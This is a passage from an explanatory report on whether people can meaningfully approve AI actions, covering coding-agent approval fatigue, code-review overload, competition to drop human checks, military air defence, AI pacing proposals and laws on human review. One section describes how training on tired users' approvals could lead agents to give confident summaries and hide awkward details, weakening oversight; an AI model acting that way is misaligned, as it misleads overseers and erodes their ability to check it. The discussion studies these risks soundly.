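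That is plausible, but other explanations also fit. Users who approve every step can correct the agent at the next prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may give the agent harder work that needs more guidance. People who find the product unhelpful probably leave before their 750th session, so the two groups are not the same people at different stages.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can interrupt often for such reasons and still miss a dangerous command, particularly one that takes effect within seconds. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely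 for that long.

Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic warns that these figures probably overstate human involvement. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for the lower involvement by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The study did not settle whether it asked at the right moments.

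### More code than reviewers can read

Most software teams have a colleague review and approve each pull request before it becomes part of the product. Agents can now produce pull requests much faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because it had more developers. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

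The company coped mainly by shifting review to AI tools. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company now handles 310 pull requests in the time it used to handle 100, so the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. This fits the skimming that queueing theory would predict for an overloaded approver. However, a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures do not show how many changes went through unread.

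The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Much of the lost human review may have been catching little, or the automated reviewers may have been catching the same problems. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, and they miss defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

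Automated review has not relieved the pressure everywhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Of those asked how reviewing had changed, 71% said they now focused more on matters such as design and purpose. This is a sensible use of their time if the tools reliably handle the details, but interviewees also described tired reviewers giving shallow reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects were writing fewer comments per line of code as the volume grew.

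### More code but few extra releases

A company gains little from writing code faster if the code then waits for people to deal with it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared AI users with similar developers, using data on more than 100,000 people on the code-hosting site GitHub. Commits, the individual changes a developer saves to a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents added.

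The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, the rise of up to 180% in coding activity led to 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. The number of new apps on app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A value this far below 1 means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two count equally and both start at 1, the standard formula is

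output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is calculated from the elasticity as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Raising AI's contribution by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, while human effort stays at 1 increases output by 24%. Unlimited AI would increase it by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for this example, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

Approval is only one of the human tasks in that formula. People also decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. The study therefore shows that people limit how much software reaches users, but it does not show how much faster releases would come if nobody reviewed the code. Some of the missing releases may also be software that someone sensibly chose not to release.

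### Whether agents make their own oversight harder

These studies mostly treat poor approval decisions as a human weakness. Mitchell and colleagues also blame the design of the agents. A user who wants a task finished also has to judge whether to let the agent continue, and each refusal delays the user's own work. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and much of what users see is the agent's own account of what it is doing.

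Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. Developers use people's approvals as evidence that an agent has done well, but a tired user approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers train the next version on those approvals, it will learn to produce more confident summaries and show fewer awkward details, and users will check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it. The argument is coherent, but it describes a risk, and they present no measurements of the whole cycle in a working product.

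One response is to give users a better view of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. With the original display, 12 participants often missed small but important errors. When they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result.

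The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants in these studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method seemed reasonable. The groups were small, but the result supports Mitchell and colleagues' view that better displays are not enough.

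Their own proposals include having users record a judgment before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and assigning approval decisions to someone who does not benefit from approving. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. Recording a judgment first may achieve little, because people in the face-matching experiment abandoned correct answers when the machine's answer differed. Grouping actions looks more promising, since users already object to plans far more often than to single commands.

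Auto mode removes most of the prompts that cause approval fatigue, but it introduces the takeover problem that Bainbridge described. After repeated blocks, it hands control to a user who may not have followed the agent's work for hours. The 1,053 testers had been answering prompts throughout their sessions, so their results cannot show how well a person would decide when called back after losing track of the work.

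## Whether competition forces out human approval

A company loses little by replacing approvers who catch as few mistakes as the testers in the coding experiment did. But competition could also push out good approvers if rivals without them are faster or cheaper. Writers on AI have debated this since 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI would be safer if it only gave advice.

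### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky argued that the Singularity Institute, a group that studied how very capable AI could become dangerous, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Under the definitions quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both first calculate which action would best achieve a given aim. A tool then describes the action and its likely consequences to a person, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes better than a person can but leaves the driving to the user.

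In the reply *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agents have two advantages over tools. They don't have to wait for people, and they can learn more efficiently because they choose what to find out next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs fewer patients than one with a fixed size. Branwen also gives a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, because an agent can match any tool by choosing only to give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting does not help. It also compares only performance at the task and leaves out the harm a wrong action could do.

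The case that competition will remove approval rests on three premises:

1. Speed decides who wins.
2. Human checks add less than they cost.
3. At least one rival will drop them.

The first premise holds in the trading races described under "Evidence from financial trading", but not in long-term investment.

For the second, Branwen cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players let several programs suggest moves and picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare openings. But chess is an easy case for the machine because its rules are fixed and both sides can see the whole board, so a human player has no equivalent of the private information that helped the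 best bail judges.

The third premise becomes more plausible as the number of rivals grows. If each of ten firms independently has a 95% chance of keeping human approval, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 60%.

In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a discussion 11 years after Karnofsky's proposal, one commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in systems that generate text, but thought Branwen's prediction was winning because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Developers have gone much further since then, but the spread of agents does not prove that competition removes human approval. Claude Code was already an agent when it asked for approval before every command. Anthropic also had a reason besides speed to change this, because its automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

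### A game with two firms

A simple game shows how two firms can both drop human approval even though both would be better off if they both kept it. Each firm chooses without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one firm's profit, and the rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps approval** | 10 | 5 |
| **Firm drops approval** | 14 | 8 |

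If the rival keeps approval, the firm earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops approval, the firm earns 8 by dropping it too and 5 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each firm earns more by dropping approval whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 8 each instead of the 10 each they would earn if both kept it.

If only one firm drops human approval, it gains partly by taking customers from its slower rival. If both drop it, neither gains customers from the other, but both still bear the cost of extra mistakes. If approval had no benefit, both firms would earn more without it, and there would be no dilemma.

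If a regulator or court charges each firm 5 for the accidents it causes by dropping approval, both firms keep approval and earn 10 each. A firm that drops approval while its rival keeps it earns 9, less than the 10 from keeping it. If the rival has dropped approval, a firm earns 3 by dropping it too and 5 by keeping it.

The size of the charge matters.

| Charge for dropping approval | Result |
|---|---|
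| Less than 3 | Both firms drop approval |
| Between 3 and 4 | One firm drops approval and the other keeps it |
| More than 4 | Both firms keep approval |

In practice, the charge depends on the chance of an accident and how much of the damage the firm pays for. If dropping approval raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 6%, and an accident does 100 of damage, the expected extra damage is 5 a year. If victims can trace only half of the accidents to the firm, its expected charge is 2.5, and both firms go back to dropping approval. A firm with assets of 40 cannot pay for a whole accident, so its expected charge is 2 even if victims trace every accident to it.

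Fining firms for accidents works best when the accidents are visible, their cause is clear and the firm can pay. Licences, insurance and the loss of customers after an accident can have the same effect as a fine. The game without a fine fits products whose harm appears years later, falls on strangers or has many possible causes.

Charging firms for accidents preserves human approval only where approvers prevent accidents. A firm that had to pay for every dangerous command its coding agents ran would replace its approvers with an automatic check if the check stopped more of those commands, and the public would be safer. A government that wants people to keep making certain decisions for other reasons, such as accountability, has to require it directly.

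Firms that compete for years also have a reason to keep approval even without a charge. Suppose each firm keeps approval for as long as the other does. A firm that drops it gains 4 in the first year, then loses 2 a year once its rival has dropped it too. If competition continues for more than two years after the first, and the firm values later profits as much as current ones, it loses more than it gains. The threat of retaliation works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and it does not deter a firm that expects to win the whole market in the first year.

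### Whether careless firms lose

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that market forces will mostly favour firms that keep AI under control, because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business. But they partly agree with Branwen about human approval. They expect that if a person has to review every action, usually either the reviewer will approve actions without real scrutiny or the system will be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They want firms to use other controls, such as audits, monitoring, tight limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdown when it crosses a safety threshold.

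Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from driverless cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its driverless-car unit. They believe that safety helped to cause these outcomes, which is persuasive for Cruise because it lost its licence. But a few companies in one industry is a small sample, and Waymo differed from its rivals in more than its attitude to safety.

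Waymo's success is also poor evidence that human approval can survive competition. The company was cautious and beat careless competitors, but its remote agents mainly give advice, and people are not involved in most driving decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to cut safety have been common. They list American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories, where companies could leave workers, customers or passengers to bear the cost of accidents. They argue that regulation ended these races by making companies pay that cost, which the charge of 5 represents in the game.

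They treat social media as the opposite case. TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. Investigators can usually establish whether a car was at fault when it hits somebody, but if a teenager becomes depressed after using several apps, it is hard to tell which one, if any, contributed. Similarly, it is easier to trace the harm when an AI agent crashes a customer's website than when it gives slightly biased advice to millions of people.

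How much a firm gains by dropping human approval also depends on what else slows it down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capability will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If developing a drug takes ten years, a company that saves a week by dropping a human approval step shortens the project by about 0.2%, which would not justify a noticeably higher risk of a failed trial.

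This protection could weaken. Kapoor and colleagues do not think such bottlenecks are permanent and want researchers to look for safe ways to shorten trials. If a company cut the ten years to ten weeks, the same one-week approval would take a tenth of the total. They also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. Competition is therefore likely to remove people first where software can check the result, and later, if at all, where the result is hard to judge.

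### The gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from single firms to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect that as AI gets better at decisions about investment, supply and resources, companies that keep strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage and perhaps become uncompetitive.

Little changes if one shop stops having staff approve refunds, but if banks, employers, newspapers and government departments all stop relying on people, many fewer people will be in a position to refuse to go along with a harmful policy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. A government that raised most of its money from taxes on AI profits would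 have less reason to keep its citizens satisfied.

Their account adds two mechanisms that the two-firm game leaves out. First, companies that expect to automate a job stop training people to do it. After some years, few people can check the machine's work, so human approval adds less than it costs, even where it was once valuable. Second, companies can use their profits from automation to influence politicians and public opinion. A charge of 5 would keep approval in the game, but the firms might persuade the government to cut it to 2.

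Kulveit and colleagues offer this as a chain of plausible steps. They do not measure how often companies drop oversight or what happens to those that keep it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenario also depends on governments failing to do what they eventually did about mines and steamboats. Kulveit and colleagues explain that this could happen because a government that depends less on its citizens may be slower to protect them, but they cannot say how likely it is.

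### Air defence and the Patriot

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. In war, speed often decides who wins, and no regulator can penalize the enemy for carelessness. A crew might detect a missile 100 km away, flying at 1,700 metres per second, about five times the speed of sound. If the crew has to launch an interceptor before the missile comes within 40 km, it has about 35 seconds to identify the target, decide and fire. When several missiles arrive together, the crew does not have time to approve each shot.

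Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, consider this problem for very fast weapons. Both worked for a defence contractor and wrote for a NATO-affiliated centre, so their essay is a proposal rather than military doctrine. They prefer management by consent because it keeps operators engaged, except when almost no time remains. They would require a human in the loop during testing, training and early use, and might then allow supervision as a step towards greater autonomy. They planned experiments but had no results to report.

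US Army Patriot air-defence batteries showed the danger of acting quickly when they shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they lacked the communications equipment to get a fuller picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

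On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

A person decided to fire the missile that hit the Tornado, but relied on the machine's classification and had little other information. In Scharre's account of the second case, the officer did not realise that making the launchers ready would start an attack. An approval step with better information might have helped in both cases, but without that information it would probably not have saved the Tornado.

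The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and called for more human oversight. The coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Even if Patriot wrongly attacked only one flight in 20,000, it would shoot down two aircraft. But Patriot also intercepted the missiles, and a slower procedure might have let some through.

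Friendly fire kills an army's own soldiers, so the army has a reason to be careful even without a regulator. It loses less when it kills foreign civilians, so it has a weaker incentive to protect them.

Current US doctrine does not settle the matter by requiring approval for every shot. Commanders adjust the rules for air-defence crews to the threat.

| Order | When crews may fire |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order |
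| Weapons tight | Only at targets they have identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | At any target they have not identified as friendly |

These orders are a form of anticipatory control. "Weapons free" saves time but puts a friendly aircraft with a broken identification signal in much greater danger. The Pentagon's weapons directive, covered under "What the law requires of human reviewers", also exempts certain supervised systems from senior review when they defend bases or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks.

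Branwen expects military pressure to push people further out of the loop. The US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Branwen cites signs that operators were starting to give approval without real scrutiny. The pressure comes from the growing number of drones as well as the speed of each decision, so a military could still run short of approvers even if it made every decision on time.

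### Rules that slow every competitor

If competition forces firms to drop human approval because it slows them down, one remedy is to slow all of them. Financial markets have tried this on a very small scale.

In the London races, a lead of five millionths of a second could be enough to win. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then completes all possible trades at one price. If the interval is a tenth of a second, that lead matters only when news arrives in the last five millionths of a second before the auction, which happens about once in 20,000 times. When news arrives earlier in the interval, the traders who receive it all get their orders in and have to compete on price.

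The Taiwan Stock Exchange held auctions about every five seconds during the trading day until March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading. This shows that a national market can run on frequent auctions, but also that an exchange may abandon them. Aquilina and colleagues used London data to calculate the saving they expect from ending the races, and did not observe it in a market that had tried this.

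Exchanges have more often tried short delays. The US exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 millionths of a second. This gives it time to update orders whose price follows the wider market before a faster trader can buy or sell at the old price. But every incoming order waits equally long, so the delay does not change who wins a race between traders.

In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by one to three milliseconds, but exempted certain orders from traders who post prices, so they could withdraw an outdated price before anyone traded on it. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, 2017) found that fast traders who posted prices gained, while trading became more costly in the Canadian market as a whole. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, a 2018 Bank of Canada working paper, found no evidence of a change in market-wide trading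 costs. Who benefits from a delay therefore depends on its details, and the overall effect of this one is uncertain.

None of these delays would bring human approval back. Even Taiwan's five seconds would have been too short for a careful review. Such delays can reduce spending on speed, but a rule meant to protect human approval has to impose a delay at least as long as the approval takes.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to stop companies from immediately using a much stronger AI model to build the next one (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wants to prevent a cycle in which each model builds its successor without human understanding. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which is long enough for people to intervene, and a qualified agency could extend it. If companies may use the model when the time runs out unless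 the agency objects, the wait works as a veto window. The agency would then be on the loop, and the protection it offers would depend on whether it could examine the model in time. A separate part of the plan would let government block training runs after testing.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with rivals. The two-firm game would predict this difference between 14 and 60 days from a company that thinks waiting is right but cannot make its rivals wait. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial"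 when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic has slowed down despite competition, but competition appears to limit how much it will slow down alone.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models led to an AI that nobody could stop, six waits would delay it by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

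These totals are upper limits, because companies continue research with their older models during the wait. If a new model made research 20% faster than its predecessor did, a company that waited 90 days to use it would lose the equivalent of 15 days of progress. The wait is therefore less of a burden on companies, but it also slows research less. It would mainly be useful for giving people time to test a model before relying on it.

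Amodei also argues that a company can lead its rivals to improve their safety practices without a law, in a "race to the top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the game, this would raise the payoff for keeping human approval. Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic also drives its rivals to build powerful AI faster and that its safety standards are still far too low. Anthropic can both improve its rivals' safety practices and speed up their AI development, and Amodei's account of recruitment does not show which effect is larger.

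Amodei wants AI companies to follow the new rules and also remain liable for harm they cause through negligence. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough. A fine after an accident deters a company only if the company and the court survive it, so the worst risks need limits in advance.

### Rivals outside the rule

A rule for all competitors can still fail if it can't be enforced against some of them. In the two-firm game, suppose only the first firm has to pay the charge of 5. The second firm drops approval because doing so earns it more whatever the first firm does. The first firm then earns 5 by keeping approval and 3 by dropping it, so it obeys the rule while its rival earns 14. If the first firm eventually goes bankrupt, neither firm will be using human approval.

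A government can prevent this by applying the charge to every firm that sells in its market, including foreign ones. The second firm would then earn 9 if it dropped approval while its rival kept it, which is less than it would earn by keeping approval too. Inspectors would have to find out how foreign companies make their decisions, which is harder than testing a finished product.

Narayanan and Kapoor think competition between countries is a smaller problem for ordinary uses of AI, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe nuclear power stations. By this reasoning, a country can require human approval of AI decisions in its hospitals even if its neighbours do not. The argument is weaker for goods that compete in export markets, and it does not cover weapons or the development of the most powerful models,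 whose effects can cross borders.

For those models, how long the leader can wait without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that US companies' lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If US companies waited 90 days for each generation of models and lost 90 days of progress each time, while Chinese companies did not wait, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a twelve-month lead after four. If each wait set US companies back only 15 days, as in the earlier example, the leads would last for about 12 and 24 generations.

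In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three stages: outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators come first because companies and governments will not trust an agreement to slow down unless somebody can verify it. Anthropic accepted them without waiting for its rivals. Amodei writes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which would slow Chinese developers whether or not they agree to a rule.

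Rivals inside the United States have not accepted a common rule either. On the day Amodei published the second essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. But they named no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement, according to Parekh's second article on the proposals. A day earlier, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

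## What the law requires of human reviewers

A government that wants people to stay involved in certain decisions has to specify what they must do. Laws use similar phrases for different duties. "Human intervention" can mean hearing an appeal after a machine has decided, while "human oversight" can mean being able to switch the machine off.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
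| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | No important decision by machine alone, with exceptions | In force since 2018; the EU is negotiating changes to the regulation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can understand, override and stop | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Human review on request after an important decision by machine alone | In force since February 2026 |
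| California privacy regulations | Notice, and often a right to opt out, when a machine replaces human decision-making | Final since September 2025; companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Issued in 2012, revised in January 2023 |

### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as a loan refusal. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions. A decision may be fully automated if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. Under the contract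 and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, according to Baum and Laux. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, so a signature alone is not enough. This standard is stricter than the causal test, which does not depend on how carefully the person reviews.

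In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether there had been meaningful human intervention in Uber's decisions to deactivate four drivers' accounts, which its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that Uber failed to demonstrate such intervention for three of the four. It had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

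Another court case concerned a machine's influence on someone else's decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to the lender, who might not know enough to explain the score.

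The judgment stops companies from avoiding the law just by adding a person at the end of the process. But the court gave no threshold for "strongly". If loan officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants below a cut-off score, the score looks decisive, but careful officers might also agree with an accurate score that often. A court would have to find out what else the officers considered.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. At present, a company may struggle to claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract if a person could have made it equally well. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could have made the decision would no longer be enough to defeat that claim. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, described by Turki, the change would have given Uber a stronger defence. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned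 that human intervention could become a formality.

The change may not survive negotiations. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped it. The Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists many amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. Parliament's draft report from the same month largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026), but Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

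Even if Article 22 stays the same, other parts of the package could make it harder to enforce. The Commission's proposal would give companies more grounds to refuse people's requests for their own data, such as when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. Without those records, a worker may be unable to prove that a reviewer did nothing.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the rule, lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do:

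- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and nothing in the list requires a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

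Article 14 mainly governs how companies design their systems. Article 26 requires organisations using those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Suppose a lender's software refuses loans immediately while a trained employee watches and can reverse any refusal. This might satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act but could still break the GDPR. No person contributes to an ordinary refusal, so under Article 22 of the GDPR it is still a decision by machine alone, and the lender needs one of the exceptions.

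Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), adopted in July, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. By October 2026 standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

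Systems already in use can stay exempt for longer. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market in June 2027, private employers can keep using it without meeting Article 14 until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The exemption spares companies the cost of rebuilding existing products, but it also encourages them to launch before the deadline and leave the design unchanged.

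### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company generally no longer needs one of the EU's exceptions to let a machine make a significant decision alone. It must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

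The Act defines a decision by machine alone as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and the government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. For most decisions, though, the UK now relies on correction after a complaint. If a machine refuses a loan, for example, a human reviewer becomes involved only if the applicant objects.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. Its rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company avoids the rules if its reviewer meets three conditions:

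1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
2. The reviewer analyses that output and any other relevant information.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer does not meet the legal requirements, the company must notify people before using the technology and give them information about it on request. In many cases it must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

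These conditions would exclude a clerk who sees only the machine's summary when other relevant information exists. But they do not measure how often the reviewer is right. They also give companies a reason to add reviewers even if they do not improve decisions, since adding them can exempt a company from the other duties. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists this kind of regulatory arbitrage among the ways the law already encourages companies to keep people involved.

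### Human judgment over weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon has explained that this judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not involve manual control. A commander might choose an area, a period and a type of target, and let the weapon select individual targets. Whether this is enough depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive is flexible but hard for outsiders to enforce.

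Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Certain defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

### Whether reviewers can do what the law asks

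In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that requiring a reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, which can increase the harm the requirement was meant to prevent.

The evidence on bail judges and recruiters supports Green's doubts about reviewers' ability. It is harder to establish that oversight legitimises bad systems, because nobody can observe whether an agency would have rejected an algorithm if no reviewer had been available. *State v. Loomis* (2016) offers some support. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because the judges kept their discretion. The court might have allowed the score anyway, but it treated human discretion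 as a safeguard without measuring how well judges used it.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit that justification for democratic review. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on the people its decisions affect. It would also delay useful systems, and an agency could have trouble testing reviewers realistically before the system is in use.

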